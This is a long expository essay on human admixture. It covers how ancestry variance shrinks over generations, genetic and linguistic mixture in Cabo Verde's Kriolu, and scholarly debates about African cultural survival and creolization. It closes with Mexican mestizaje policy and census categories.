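If a town's ancestry averages 50 per cent from each of two sources, everyone might have half their ancestry from each, or the town might consist of two groups that have never had children together. The variance of individual ancestry distinguishes these cases. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical person is from the mean.

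Suppose equal numbers of people from groups A and B found a settlement, nobody else joins, and people choose partners without regard to ancestry. Each founder's share of A ancestry is either 1 or 0, so every founder is 0.5 from the mean of 0.5, and the variance is 0.25. A child's share is the average of its parents' shares. The average of two independent quantities with equal variance has half that variance, so the variance halves each generation.

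| Generation | Variance | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 0.25 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 9 |

After five generations the average is still 50 per cent, but most people are now within about 9 points of it. Each person descends from 32 founders, or fewer if some appear more than once in the family tree, and few people have founders nearly all from one side. Real genomes vary slightly more, because each parent passes on a random selection of their DNA.

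The calculation gives a rough test of how a real population mixed. On Santiago, the largest island of Cabo Verde, African ancestry averages 71 per cent with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the islanders had mixed once and then paired off at random, the spread would have fallen to that level in just over four generations, or about a century. On Fogo, where the average is 48 per cent and the standard deviation is 7 points, it would have taken nearly six. But the Portuguese began to settle Cabo Verde in the 1460s, some twenty generations ago, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, and probably more than one. New people kept arriving, and islanders did not choose partners at random, least of all under slavery.

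Later arrivals can also change the average. Suppose that a mixed population starts with half its ancestry from group A, and that in every generation one parent in ten is a newcomer from group B. The other nine-tenths of the parents come from the existing population, so A's share falls to nine-tenths of what it was. After *t* generations it is

*p_t* = *p_0* × 0.9^*t*

where *p_0* is the share at the start. It falls from 50 per cent to 45, then to 40.5, and after ten generations to about 17 per cent. Newcomers never made up more than a tenth of the parents, and no generation would have noticed a sudden change.

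According to research Barth cited, the Yao of southern China also took in outsiders at a rate of one in ten in each generation. If those outsiders had as many children as everyone else, only about 35 per cent of Yao ancestry would come from the original Yao after ten generations. They remained Yao, but the formula would give the same 35 per cent if the newcomers had conquered them and imposed their own language.

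### Ancestry and speech in Cabo Verde

Cabo Verde is a good place to compare genes and speech because the islands had no inhabitants before the Portuguese brought enslaved Africans there. The islands' language, Kriolu, takes most of its words from Portuguese. Between 2010 and 2018, Laurent and colleagues, a team of geneticists and linguists, interviewed and recorded 233 unrelated Kriolu speakers from all nine inhabited islands and took DNA samples. Their study covers both genetic and linguistic mixture.

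To date the genetic mixing, researchers simulated many possible histories for each island, varying the timing and size of arrivals from each continent, and kept those that best matched the real DNA. How much ancestry varied between individuals was among the most useful clues for choosing between histories. On six islands, the best fit was a founding mixture followed by two later episodes from each continent. The first mixing came early on every island, before the great expansion of the slave trade in the mid-seventeenth century. On Brava, Maio, Boa Vista and São Vicente, it came long before the island had a lasting population, so the first permanent settlers there were largely people of mixed descent from elsewhere in the archipelago.

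The simulations indicate little mixing from the mid-seventeenth to the early nineteenth century, when ships carried the most captives through Cabo Verde, and more after the abolition of the slave trade and slavery. One explanation is that most of these captives were soon shipped onward, so they did not stay and have children who would have changed the population's ancestry. Another is that colonists enforced stricter segregation as the plantation economy grew. The dates are approximate. The model allowed each island's population to grow or stay constant but not to crash, despite the famines and epidemics in the historical record, and it yielded little information about the island of Sal.

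At the population level, genetic and linguistic ancestry match well. The African elements of Kriolu come mainly from Wolof, Temne and the Mande family, which includes Mandinka. Languages from farther south, such as Kikongo and Kimbundu, contributed much less, and people from those regions also contributed little to the islanders' DNA. This is stronger evidence than similarities found by searching all the languages of West Africa, because the DNA independently narrows the list of possible sources.

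Researchers have also asked whether Kriolu speakers with more African ancestry speak the language differently. Paul Verdu, a French geneticist, and Marlyse Baptista, a linguist who studies Kriolu, first examined this with colleagues in a 2017 paper, "Parallel Trajectories of Genetic and Linguistic Admixture in a Genetically Admixed Creole Population", which covered only Santiago. They scored each speaker's use of words and expressions of African origin and found that the score rose with African ancestry. According to the University of Michigan's *a key to what makes us human*, the team found that distinctive ways of speaking pass from parent to child in much the same way as genetic traits.

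The 2023 study extended the comparison to all the islands and found a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. This correlation is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but it is weak, because differences in ancestry account for roughly 4 per cent (0.21 squared) of the differences in people's ranking on the speech score. The correlations were similar for expressions of purely African origin (0.16) and for those with both an African and a European source (0.18).

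Some of the correlation between ancestry and speech may also come from differences between islands. People from Santiago have the most African ancestry, and their Kriolu differs from that of the northwestern islands, so pooling the islands could produce a correlation even if ancestry and speech were unrelated within each one. Differences between islands cannot explain the 2017 result, which came from Santiago alone, although villages there may also differ. Either way, no gene makes people choose an African word, so it is more likely that families and neighbourhoods passed on both ancestry and speech.

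Birthplace mattered more than ancestry. The farther apart two people were born, the more they differed genetically (a correlation of 0.29) and in how they spoke (0.28). Within a single island, the genetic correlation was stronger, but the linguistic one was weaker and, after an adjustment for age, could have been due to chance. People seem to have found partners close to home but picked up speech from across their island. Age differences were also linked to speech differences, which would not happen if children simply copied their parents. Years of schooling made little difference.

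The study also hints that mothers influence how their children speak more than fathers do. After accounting for a speaker's own birthplace, the mother's birthplace still had a small link with how the person spoke, and the father's had none. Genetically, both parents' birthplaces mattered about equally. Earlier genetic work had found that the islands' founding mothers were mostly African and their founding fathers mostly European, yet the language these mothers passed on had mostly Portuguese words. *Reconciling the father tongue and mother tongue hypotheses in Indo-European populations*, a comparison of genes and languages in Europe and Asia, suggests this can happen when a woman learns her husband's language and teaches it to their children. In Cabo Verde, many of the men held the women in slavery, so the women may have had little choice.

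### Genetic mixing and borrowing worldwide

Creole speakers are a small and unusual part of humanity, so it helps to check whether mixture has similar effects elsewhere. In *Patterns of genetic admixture reveal similar rates of borrowing across diverse scenarios*, Graff, Blasi and colleagues (2025) used DNA as evidence that two populations had met, since most of the world lacks written records of such contact. They searched data on 4,768 people from 558 populations for groups with ancestry from two sources whose languages belonged to different families. The smaller source had to supply at least 5 per cent of the ancestry. They then added cases from published research, which brought the total to 126 pairs of populations.

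One pair of languages that Graff and colleagues compared is Spanish and Quechua, which is spoken in the Andes. Some Quechua speakers have Iberian ancestors, but the two languages are unrelated. The researchers compared grammar and sound patterns, including whether the object comes before or after the verb, and left out borrowed words. Because unrelated languages share many features by chance, they also compared randomly chosen pairs of unrelated languages. These pairs matched on about two-thirds of the features in a database of grammar.

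Genetic mixture between populations raised the chance that their languages shared a feature by about 4 percentage points in that database, and by about 7 in another that also covered sounds. The increase was similar whether the populations came from the same part of the world or had met through colonial conquest. Four points is a small increase, given how much contact it takes for two populations to have many children together.

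These results cover only populations that kept a language from one side of their ancestry, because the method required it. A Quechua-speaking community with a quarter of its ancestry from Spain still speaks Quechua, perhaps with a few more Spanish-like patterns than it would otherwise have had. Michif, which combines French and Cree, is exceptional, but even its proportions of the two languages do not follow from its speakers' ancestry. Creoles are harder to classify, but their speakers also share one language however much their ancestry differs. People on Fogo have 23 percentage points less African ancestry than people on Santiago, and both groups speak Kriolu.

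Mixture made some features less alike. In the grammar database, 34 per cent of feature settings were more likely to be shared after genetic contact, 18 per cent were less likely, and the rest showed no clear change. When the populations came from the same region, stress and intonation tended to diverge. Anthropologists call this schismogenesis, in which groups in contact make themselves more different. This pattern fits Barth's view that a boundary can persist while people cross it, since neighbours who marry one another may still want to sound distinct. But Graff and colleagues did not observe anyone's motives, and the features that converged or diverged varied so much between kinds of contact that they saw a large element of chance.

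*An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity* (Graff, 2026) reports that, across the world, genetic diversity tends to be higher where grammatical diversity is lower. This is partly because when populations mix, their ancestry becomes more varied while their languages become more alike. Isolated groups gain fewer new ancestors and are more likely to keep unusual grammars. So although genes and languages often spread with the same people, mixing affects them differently.

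### What the correlations show about continuity

A correlation between ancestry and speech suggests that African expressions in Kriolu were passed on partly in families and places with more African ancestry, and were not only words that everyone on the islands picked up equally. A new people formed this way has a better claim to continue the older peoples than a population that only borrowed vocabulary from traders.

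The same thing seems to have happened on São Tomé, another island colony that Portugal built on slave labour. *The Genes of Freedom* compares three creole-speaking communities there and on neighbouring Príncipe. The Angolares, who descend from Maroons, are genetically very distinct and show signs of long isolation and marriage among relatives. Their creole contains more from the Bantu languages of central and southern Africa than the other creoles do, and a male line common among them probably came from Angola. The study suggests that a few dominant men had an outsized influence on both the genes and the language. It has DNA from only 25 islanders, but a small, isolated group of founders is where one would most expect ancestry and language to pass on together.

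We could conclude much less from the absence of a correlation. If Cabo Verdeans chose their partners at random from now on, the variance of their ancestry would keep shrinking, as in the first calculation, until nearly everyone had about the same percentage. There would then be almost no differences in ancestry for speech to correlate with, even if Kriolu kept every African word it has today. A correlation of 0.21 therefore measures only how far people who differ in ancestry also differ in speech, not how much of the parent languages survived.

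Elsewhere, whole populations, such as the Garifuna and most African Americans, combine one people's ancestry with another's language. Arias, Emlen and colleagues (2022) describe a mismatch between genes and language in the Amazon, among speakers of Tanimuka and neighbouring Yukuna. Such mismatches may be less common than they seem. *More Rule than Exception* finds that grammars and genomes agree, with fairly few exceptions, among speakers of the language family that includes Finnish and Hungarian. But it also warns against reading too much into such correlations, especially while it is uncertain when languages split and spread.

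Even complete agreement would not settle the question of continuity. In the second calculation, A's share falls towards zero but never reaches it, and no percentage marks the point at which the descendants stop continuing A. Anyone who proposed a cutoff, such as 10 or 25 per cent, would have to justify it by something other than genetics.

DNA can still correct mistakes about descent. It would count against a belief that the Africans who passed through Cabo Verde left no descendants there, or that the islanders came from all of West and Central Africa in equal measure. Linguists can also use it to choose the languages most worth comparing with a creole. But two populations may each have 17 per cent of their ancestry from the same older people, and one may still use that people's language and call itself by its name, while the other may have learned of the connection only from a DNA test.

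## How much of the older cultures survives in a creole culture?

Geneticists can estimate how much of a population's DNA resembles that of each older population, but nobody can do the same for its culture. A Cuban woman may honour a West African god under the name of a Catholic saint, with songs in a language she does not otherwise speak, and there is no obvious way to express this as a percentage. Since the 1930s, scholars have disagreed about what to count when they ask how much African culture survived in the Americas.

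The mixing they study took place under slavery. Owners decided where enslaved people lived and who they worked with, sold parents away from their children, and often punished African religious practices. Some customs therefore disappeared even though people wanted to keep them.

### Frazier and Herskovits

E. Franklin Frazier, a Black sociologist at Howard University, thought that slavery had destroyed most African culture in the United States. In *The Negro Family in the United States* (1939), he argued that capture and sale had broken up African families and that enslaved people had to build new ones under American conditions. Since owners could sell a husband at any time, many households came to depend on mothers and grandmothers. In the New Jersey State Library's summary of his view, Black Americans gradually "sloughed off" their African past.

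Melville Herskovits, a white anthropologist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Myth of the Negro Past* (1941) that parts of African culture had survived slavery. Most people at the time assumed that slavery had destroyed everything African, according to The New Republic's *Out of Africa*. Herskovits had done fieldwork in West Africa, Haiti and Suriname, and he found similar customs on both sides of the Atlantic. He thought some had survived nearly unchanged, but that more often people had fitted an old meaning to a new form, which he called reinterpretation. He suggested, for example, that Black Southerners had taken readily to Baptist immersion because West Africans worshipped river gods. Frazier's simpler explanation was that Baptist preachers had worked hard to convert enslaved people.

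In the early 1940s Frazier and Herskovits both did research in Salvador, in the Brazilian state of Bahia. *USA & Brazil in gantois* notes that they worked with members of the same house of candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion. They then published opposite conclusions about the city's black families in the *American Sociological Review* in 1942 and 1943. Many couples in Salvador lived together without being legally married, and some men had children in more than one household. Frazier thought that these families had grown out of local circumstances and owed little to African rules. Herskovits thought that they reinterpreted West African polygyny, in which each wife had her own house and raised her children there.

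Neither man could prove his case by studying the families. A present custom may resemble an old one because people passed it down, or because poverty and insecurity produced something similar, and they had few records of the generations in between to show which had happened. The New Jersey State Library describes the dispute as one of degree, since neither man thought everything or nothing had survived. But they also disagreed about what a resemblance proves, and more fieldwork of the same kind would not have settled that.

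Herskovits also thought that white people found it easier to despise a people they believed had no past, while Frazier worried that talk of African survivals would help those who claimed that Black Americans were too foreign to be full citizens. *An American Dilemma* (1944), the large study of American race relations led by the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, is closer to Frazier's view. It attributes the differences between Black culture and general American culture mostly to American conditions, even where particular forms were African.

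In 1945 Herskovits published a scale that rated Black communities from "very African" to only a trace of African culture. He put the Maroons of the Suriname forest at the top and Black people in northern American cities near the bottom. Almost everywhere, he rated music, folklore and religion higher than tools and economic life. Slavery explains much of this, because owners controlled how enslaved people worked but had less reason to care what stories they told.

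### Mintz and Price on new institutions

The American anthropologists Sidney Mintz and Richard Price gave a different answer in *The Birth of African-American Culture* (1992), an essay they had written twenty years earlier. They argued that the Africans who landed in a colony were mostly "crowds" of strangers from many societies. They wrote that "what the slaves shared at the outset was their enslavement", and argued that these strangers became communities only by making a common culture.

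Mintz and Price's argument depends on the difference between knowing a custom and having the institution that keeps it going. A captive priest might remember every ritual of his temple, but he had lost the other priests, the initiates and the town that had supported them. Enslaved people therefore had to create new institutions, and Mintz and Price believed that this process began during the Middle Passage, the voyage across the Atlantic. In several colonies, people who had crossed on the same ship treated one another as kin for life, and in some places they considered sex between shipmates incest.

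Mintz and Price used the birth of twins to explain what Africans could still contribute to a creole culture. Some West African peoples honoured twins, while others considered them dangerous and killed them. In their hypothetical example, a woman on a new plantation gives birth to twins, and the people around her come from both kinds of society. They disagree about what to do, but they all expect twins to need a special ritual. Someone who knows a suitable one performs it, perhaps with additions from other people, and people on the plantation may repeat it for the next twins. The resulting ritual is new, although the expectation behind it came from Africa.

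Mintz and Price compared such shared expectations to the grammar of a language, which speakers follow without being able to state it. They thought most of the African inheritance lay at this level, for example in ideas about what causes misfortune or how to treat the dead. This allowed them to agree with Frazier that slavery had destroyed African institutions and with Herskovits that Africans had brought a great deal with them.

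The theory is hard to test, because a researcher who describes a principle broadly enough can find it nearly anywhere. Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist who studied under both men, raised another problem. He called what enslaved people created a "repeated miracle" because they did it against all odds. But he wanted to know how their shared principles survived the power of Europeans, and when people who worked all day under guard found the time and space to turn them into institutions. Evidence from particular places partly answers his questions. In Jamaica, for example, planters saved money by making enslaved people grow their own food on plots in the hills, where they worked with less supervision and could pass plots on to their children.

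Some critics also objected that the two men had generalised from the wrong region. Publishers Weekly's review noted their heavy reliance on Caribbean examples. *Reflections on the Scholarship of African Origins and Influence in American Slavery*, a hostile essay, complains that neither had published anything of consequence on slave art or religion in North America. It adds that they had simply replaced an old title that mentioned the Caribbean, and calls the book typical of a "scholarship of avoidance".

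### Captives from the same region

Historians of Africa disputed the idea that captives arrived as a mixed crowd. Slave ships often took most of their captives from one stretch of coast, and planters in one colony might buy from the same traders for years, so many people on a plantation could have spoken the same or closely related languages. John Thornton argued that Mintz and Price had exaggerated the diversity of Atlantic Africa, and that people on large plantations could usually find others from their own nation. Michael Gomez's *Exchanging Our Country Marks* (1998) has separate chapters on what became of different African groups in the American South. Paul Lovejoy accused the "creolization school" of cutting Africans off from their own history and overstating how European the new cultures were.

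Price (2003), in *O Milagre da Crioulização*, replied to all three. He denied that he and Mintz had ever thought Africans started from nothing, and said he saw their diversity as a reason for them to combine their customs, not as an obstacle. He also questioned some of the evidence. Gomez cites a very old man in Georgia who could still sing an African song in the 1930s as a sign that African languages had been passed down. Price answered that his Russian-born grandmother had taught him one song, and his wife's Swedish grandfather had taught her one sentence, but neither grandchild had learned the language.

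Thornton suggested that on the eve of the Haitian Revolution, Kikongo was probably the most common first language in Saint-Domingue, or close behind French. Price pointed out that there was also Haitian Creole, which most of these people must have used to talk to one another. So a large group from one region can keep its own language for a generation while its children grow up speaking another.

The timing of creolization depended on how many Africans were still arriving. In *Time Space and the Evolution of Afro American Society*, Berlin (1980) compared the northern colonies, the Chesapeake (Virginia and Maryland) and the lowcountry (the rice-growing coast of South Carolina and Georgia), and found that differences between Africans and locally born people emerged at different times and with different force in each. Price cites figures from the historian Philip Morgan showing that most enslaved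 people in Virginia were locally born by 1720, and 95 per cent by 1780, whereas in South Carolina the African-born were the majority until the middle of the century and still about a third in 1780. Thornton observed that African culture was arriving in early South Carolina rather than surviving there.

Two communities with unusually concentrated African origins favour Price's view. Lorena Walsh traced the enslaved community of Carter's Grove, a Virginia plantation where many people came from the same part of Africa. One reviewer concluded from her book that creolization had gone quickly even there, although Walsh herself later sided with Gomez. Maroons founded the second community, Palenque de San Basilio, in what is now Colombia. The linguist Armin Schwegler found that its founders mostly spoke Kikongo and other Bantu languages, yet they seem to have used a creole from very early on. He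 also showed that the village's funeral songs, which sound more African than anything else there, were composed in the eighteenth or nineteenth century in Spanish and the local creole, with some African words added and others that only sounded African.

Price is more receptive to studies of a single event, and found Thornton's work on the Stono Rebellion of 1739, in South Carolina, illuminating. Thornton argued that the leaders came from the Catholic kingdom of Kongo and had probably been soldiers, which would explain why they marched towards Spanish Florida and how they fought. People who had grown up in Kongo evidently still drew on that upbringing in Carolina. The disagreement is about what their grandchildren inherited, and the evidence that African nations lasted that long in North America is much weaker. Even Gomez held that Black Americans gradually came to think of themselves in terms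 of race instead of ethnicity.

### The Saramaka

Price's own evidence came mainly from the Saramaka, a Maroon people of Suriname with whom he and his wife, the anthropologist Sally Price, had lived in the 1960s. The Saramaka's ancestors escaped from coastal plantations into the rainforest in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries and fought the Dutch colonists from there. In 1762 the colonists signed a treaty that recognised the Saramaka's freedom, a century before slavery ended in Suriname. The Saramaka speak a creole with many English and Portuguese words.

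Price's research in the Dutch archives indicates that by the middle of the eighteenth century the Saramaka no longer gave African ethnic origins much importance in identifying individuals or groups. This is notable because they lived beyond the reach of owners and missionaries, where African nations would have been most likely to stay intact. Several Saramaka clans have names that come from the plantations their founders fled. The Matjau, for example, are named after a planter called Machado. Price concluded that by 1762 their culture was already much closer to that of the Saramaka today than to that of any African society.

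Price also admitted that the Saramaka had probably influenced his essay with Mintz too much. Their ancestors had combined their cultures faster and more smoothly than people elsewhere, and some readers took this to be typical. Trouillot and Morgan, who read his draft, told him not to concede too much about speed. Research also cannot reach the beginning of the process. Historians keep finding that it began earlier than they had thought, but nobody recorded the first agreements among people on a plantation, such as how to treat twins.

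African influences are nevertheless easy to find among the Saramaka. Bilby (2009), in *African American Memory at the Crossroads*, reviewed Price's later book about Tooy, a Saramaka healer who knew many songs and phrases in ritual languages, some of which Price could trace to fairly specific parts of Africa. Bilby thinks Saramaka culture may be the "most African" in the Americas, because Europeans contributed little to it, and also highly creolized, because its makers combined elements from many African peoples. He accepts Price's finding that few customs came directly from Africa unchanged. The New York Review of Books made a similar point about Price's earlier work: Maroon communities felt African to observers, but the particular African models for their institutions were hard to find.

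Saramaka accounts do not settle the matter either. The Saramaka regard some of their rites as African and others, such as those for the Vodú and Apúku spirits, as discoveries their ancestors made in the forest. Price thinks this pride in local discovery can hide real African continuities. *Vodú*, for instance, is almost certainly a Gbe word for a god.

Two examples from the Aluku, a neighbouring Maroon people, show that a custom's resemblance to African ones can reveal continuity but mislead about the custom's age. When someone dies, two bearers carry the body through the village, and people interpret its movements as answers to their questions. Bilby considers this a fairly clear case of continuity, because several West African peoples questioned the dead in the same way. The drum music called *aleke* also sounds ancient, and specialists in West African music have told him that it sounds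 purely African. But young people among the Ndyuka, another Maroon people, created it in the 1950s, drawing on both older Maroon drumming and newer music, and named it after Alexander, a visitor from the coast. Bilby thinks it reasonable to call *aleke* both a recent invention and evidence of a long musical tradition. If he is right, people can carry on an older culture through new customs as well as inherited ones, which supports Mintz and Price's theory and makes Herskovits's scale harder to use.

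### Ortiz, Brathwaite and Glissant on what is new

Caribbean writers working on the same problem had been more interested in the new cultures that had formed than in how much African culture survived. Each described slavery's role in forming these cultures differently.

Fernando Ortiz, a Cuban scholar, coined the word "transculturation" in *Cuban Counterpoint* (1940), a study of tobacco and sugar. He disliked the term "acculturation", which English-speaking anthropologists used for the effects of contact, because it suggested that one people simply took on another's culture. He thought that when cultures meet, people lose part of their old culture, acquire parts of another, and create something that neither culture had before. He compared the result to a child, who has something of both parents but always differs from each.

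Cuban Santería is a good example. Yoruba captives lost the towns and royal courts that had supported their gods' shrines. They adopted Catholic saints and matched Changó, the god of thunder, with Saint Barbara. They also created houses of worship where one community served many gods, whereas in West Africa a shrine had more often belonged to a particular god and lineage. According to this theory, a new culture always combines parts of its parent cultures with something new, so the theory alone is not enough to determine which part is larger.

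Ortiz wrote that the Africans' cultures were crushed in Cuba like cane in the rollers of a sugar mill, so he did not present transculturation as an equal exchange. But he also applied the term to everyone who had come to the island, including the Spaniards, and he described masters and slaves as living in a common terror, the slaves of punishment and the masters of revenge. That description is accurate but incomplete, and it can make slavery sound like a misfortune that both sides shared.

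Kamau Brathwaite made inequality part of his theory of creolization. In *The Development of Creole Society in Jamaica, 1770–1820* (1971), he distinguished two processes. In acculturation, one group absorbs another's culture through force and example. Enslaved people newly arrived in Jamaica went through a "seasoning" of up to three years, in which owners gave them new names and put them to work beside experienced slaves, who taught them the language and the routine. In interculturation, people who live close together influence one another without planning to. White children learned to talk from Black nurses, and in 1802 the governor's wife, Lady Nugent, complained of the broken English she heard from white ladies.

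Brathwaite disagreed with the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who had described Jamaica under slavery as so disorganised and brutal that it hardly counted as a society. Brathwaite thought it was a society, and a creative one, but that it had failed. The white elite looked to Britain for its standards and despised the culture of the people it owned, although it had absorbed some of that culture. Jamaicans had therefore made something new together but could not acknowledge it as theirs.

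This also made him wary of tracing single customs to Africa. The historian Monica Schuler had connected myal, a Jamaican religion of healing and spirit possession, with Central Africa. According to Price, Brathwaite replied that this might have been true of its origins, but that in Jamaica myal was part of a larger creole whole that included jonkonnu, the masked dances at Christmas, and obeah, the use of spiritual power to heal or harm. His reply is compatible with Schuler's claim, since a practice can come from Central Africa and still change its meaning because of the practices around it.

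Édouard Glissant, a poet and philosopher from Martinique, emphasized novelty the most. In *Creolization in the Making of the Americas* (Glissant, 2008; first published in 1995), he distinguished creolization from *métissage*, or crossbreeding. He thought one can more or less predict the results of crossbreeding from the ingredients, but creolization is unpredictable because it adds something the ingredients did not contain. He rejected describing creolization as a mixture with a percentage for each part. He did not regard the United States as creolized in this sense, because Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans could keep their own identities side by side.

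Slavery is central to Glissant's explanation. He contrasted European migrants, who brought their furniture and family pictures, with the "naked migrant", the African who arrived with only traces of a language and of fading gods. These Africans had to imagine a culture from fragments and combine them with whatever else they met. Glissant described a loss almost as great as the one Frazier described, but he reached a very different conclusion because he thought that working from traces made people more inventive. He wrote that the plantation's rule was absolute separation, but that white and Black people influenced each other in spite of it.

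His claim of unpredictability seems too strong, at least for language, since much of a creole's grammar can be traced to its lexifier or to its speakers' first languages. The claim is more plausible for culture as a whole, though even there the apparent unpredictability may partly reflect how little anyone recorded at the time. He was also careless about some of the history, writing that the Caribs and Arawaks were all slaughtered except for a tiny group in Dominica, which leaves out the Garifuna.

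In *Créolisation, Creolization, and Créolité*, Price (2017) objected that Glissant had turned a historical process into a philosophical idea, and that writers who followed him often described what ought to happen. Price wanted to know who had met whom, where and when. "Human beings meet and engage one another; cultures do not", he wrote. He also reported another scholar's view that Glissant's early work was much closer to that of the historians. By the 1990s some writers were using "creolization" for almost any modern mixture, such as the way people in Tokyo adapt foreign fashions. Price, Mintz and Trouillot preferred to keep the word for the early Caribbean, where strangers were suddenly thrown together and had to create new institutions under "vastly unequal power". This restriction seems useful because without it the word no longer indicates that most of the people involved had no choice.

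### Voss on persistence and power

While the Caribbean debate was about invention, many archaeologists of colonialism, according to Voss, wanted to explain how colonised peoples had persisted. They had grown dissatisfied with theories of cultural change, including creolization and hybridity, and adopted ethnogenesis as a compromise. They interpreted a community's new name or customs as ways of remaking an old identity so that it could survive.

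Voss objects to stretching the term in this way. If every change counts as a way of staying the same, no evidence could show that a people had become a different one. She calls the emphasis on continuity "somewhat utopic". Applied to slavery, it would also understate the damage by treating what people made after losing their families, priests and languages as merely another form of what they had lost.

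Archaeologists had good reasons to stress persistence. In 1925 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber described the Ohlone of the San Francisco Bay area as extinct for practical purposes, although their descendants still lived there. Some Ohlone have had to argue against that judgement ever since. People who must prove continuity to get their rights recognised may not welcome a scholar who calls them new. Archaeologists can accept Voss's proposal without denying such continuity, because they can still study it as persistence.

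Her other objection is that archaeologists neglect how people use a new identity to rule others, as the Californios she studied did. Their new name freed them from a low rank, but it also sharpened the line between them and the Native Californians whose labour they used. She also warns that the growing use of human remains in such research raises ethical questions, and that the link between a body and an identity is uncertain.

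The Saramaka had to exercise this kind of power too. The treaty of 1762 that recognised their freedom also required them to return anyone who escaped from the plantations afterwards. They hid some of these fugitives and handed others over.

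## Can mixing make the parent peoples disappear?

The Saramaka formed an ocean away from the African peoples their ancestors came from, so those peoples could continue in Africa whatever happened in Suriname. When peoples mix on the same land, one of them can eventually disappear without a massacre or an expulsion if all its descendants come to belong to another people.

Mixing can have three outcomes for a parent people. It may live on beside the new people, as the Cree and the French did beside the Métis. Another parent may absorb it, so that its descendants become ordinary members of that people. Or all the parents may cease to exist as separate peoples, leaving only the new one. Something like this happened in northern France, where Germanic-speaking Frankish kings took over a Latin-speaking population in the late fifth century. The people who became the French took their name from the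 Franks and their language from the Gallo-Romans, and within a few hundred years hardly anyone there distinguished between the two groups.

The outcome can also vary by region. A people may dissolve in the cities and continue in its villages, as several have in Mexico.

### Juno's bargain in the *Aeneid*

Virgil described absorption in the *Aeneid*, the Latin epic he wrote in the 20s BC. Aeneas brings the survivors of Troy to Italy and fights the local peoples for a place to settle. Near the end of Book 12, with the Trojans about to win, Jupiter asks his wife Juno to stop opposing them. She agrees on condition that the Latins keep their name, language and dress, and that the name of Troy disappear as the city did.

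Jupiter grants this. In the Latin text, printed in Dickinson College Commentaries' *Iunonem interea rex omnipotentis Olympi*, he says the Trojans will be mixed *corpore tantum*, "in body only", and *subsident*, a verb that can mean "settle" or "sink". In the verse translation on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, they merely "infuse the mixture of its blood". So the Trojans contribute ancestry, while the language and the name come from the Latins. The source of the religion is less clear, because Jupiter promises to add sacred rites without saying whose they are. Earlier in the same book, however, Aeneas offered to supply the gods and rites himself.

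The poem shows how a Roman could imagine absorption as an honour, though it is not evidence about early Italy, where archaeologists have found no sign of a Trojan migration. Virgil's readers had lived through something similar, since Rome had extended citizenship to most of Italy after a war in 91–87 BC, and peoples such as the Etruscans were giving up their languages for Latin. Juno's terms are odd because the winners disappear. Virgil prepares for this by leaving many of the Trojan women behind in Sicily, so most children of the settlement would have had Italian mothers.

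### Two plans for a mestizo nation

In Mexico, politicians and scholars made mixture a national programme. Under Spanish rule, officials had classified people by descent and governed Indigenous communities as separate "republics of Indians". After independence in 1821, the new republic abolished these distinctions in law. Saldívar and Walsh (2014), in *Racial and Ethnic Identities in Mexican Statistics*, describe how Indigenous communities lost their legal status, while statisticians grouped mixed and Black people together as mestizos. After the revolution that began in 1910, many intellectuals wrongly blamed the violence on the Indigenous population and proposed mixture, or *mestizaje*, as the solution.

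Manuel Gamio, an anthropologist who had studied under Franz Boas in New York, made one version of the case in *Forjando patria* ("Forging a fatherland", 1916). He thought Mexico's governments had failed because they knew nothing about how most Mexicans lived or thought. He argued that they should study Indigenous people closely and then bring them into the nation. This approach, which became known as *indigenismo*, shaped official policy for decades.

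Gamio opposed counting people by race, partly because he feared it would stir up prejudice. In 1934 he had researchers count objects in parts of three states. He classed grinding stones, sandals, canoes and maize tortillas as Indigenous, and ploughs, saddles, phonographs and marijuana as European. He rated every Indigenous object deficient and every European one efficient, except marijuana, which he called harmful. He listed no mestizo objects. Saldívar and Walsh point out that Gamio saw the mestizo as a condition of mixture between two older cultures, not as a separate people. Andersen objects to a similar definition of the Métis.

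José Vasconcelos, Mexico's education minister from 1921 to 1924, had less interest in Indigenous life. In *La raza cósmica* ("The cosmic race", 1925), he predicted that the white, Black, Indigenous and Asian races would fuse in Latin America into a fifth and final race with the best qualities of each. He wrote against the United States, where most states then banned marriage between white and Black people, and against the belief that mixture causes decline.

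But he did not expect the four races to contribute equally. He wrote that Indigenous people had no way into the future except through modern, Latin civilization, and that people would come to choose partners by beauty, so the "uglier" lineages, among which he included Black people, would gradually die out by choice. *¿Cómo leer La raza cósmica?* notes that the book's interpretation is much debated, and separates its arguments about race from its philosophy of history, its politics and its travel writing. That helps explain how the book has inspired readers who would reject much of what it says about race. Still, it fairly plainly predicts that all the parent peoples would end, but that European language and religion would carry on in their descendants.

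### Schools and censuses

The government put these ideas into practice mainly through rural schools. Teachers taught in Spanish, and many Indigenous adults remember being hit for speaking their own language. Rafael Ramírez, a senior official for rural schools, warned teachers in the 1920s not to give orders in the pupils' language, because the teachers might then join the pupils' culture instead of the pupils joining theirs. In 1926 the government opened a boarding school in Mexico City for young men from Indigenous communities, who were supposed to go home and spread what they had learned. Many preferred to stay in the capital, and the school closed within a few years. Bilingual schooling reached Indigenous areas on a large scale only in the 1970s.

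Census categories affected how many Indigenous people there seemed to be in Mexico, though they did not make anyone stop being Indigenous. In 1895, officials counted anyone who spoke both Spanish and an Indigenous language as a Spanish speaker, so a Zapotec farmer who had learned enough Spanish to sell his maize was not counted as Indigenous. They recorded about 2 million people who spoke only an Indigenous language, 16 per cent of Mexicans. The census no longer had a category for Black people.

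According to *Más desindianización* (2011), census officials in 1921 asked people whether they considered themselves Indigenous, mixed or white. About 29 per cent chose Indigenous and 59 per cent mixed. These figures are shaky, because Broadstreet's *The Creation and Survival of Unreliable Data* reports that the census missed many towns and probably overcounted some whole states. Officials did not repeat the question. From 1940 they asked about customs, such as whether people wore shoes or sandals, slept in a bed or on a mat, and ate wheat bread.

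In Mexico's 1950 census, the apparent size of the Indigenous population depended heavily on the measure used. Around 45 per cent of Mexicans ate more maize than wheat, and over 40 per cent wore sandals or went barefoot, but only 11 per cent spoke an Indigenous language. Officials who hoped the country was becoming less Indigenous found the figures on customs discouraging. Over the next three decades they turned those questions into measures of poverty, such as whether a house had piped water, and kept language as the test of who was Indigenous.

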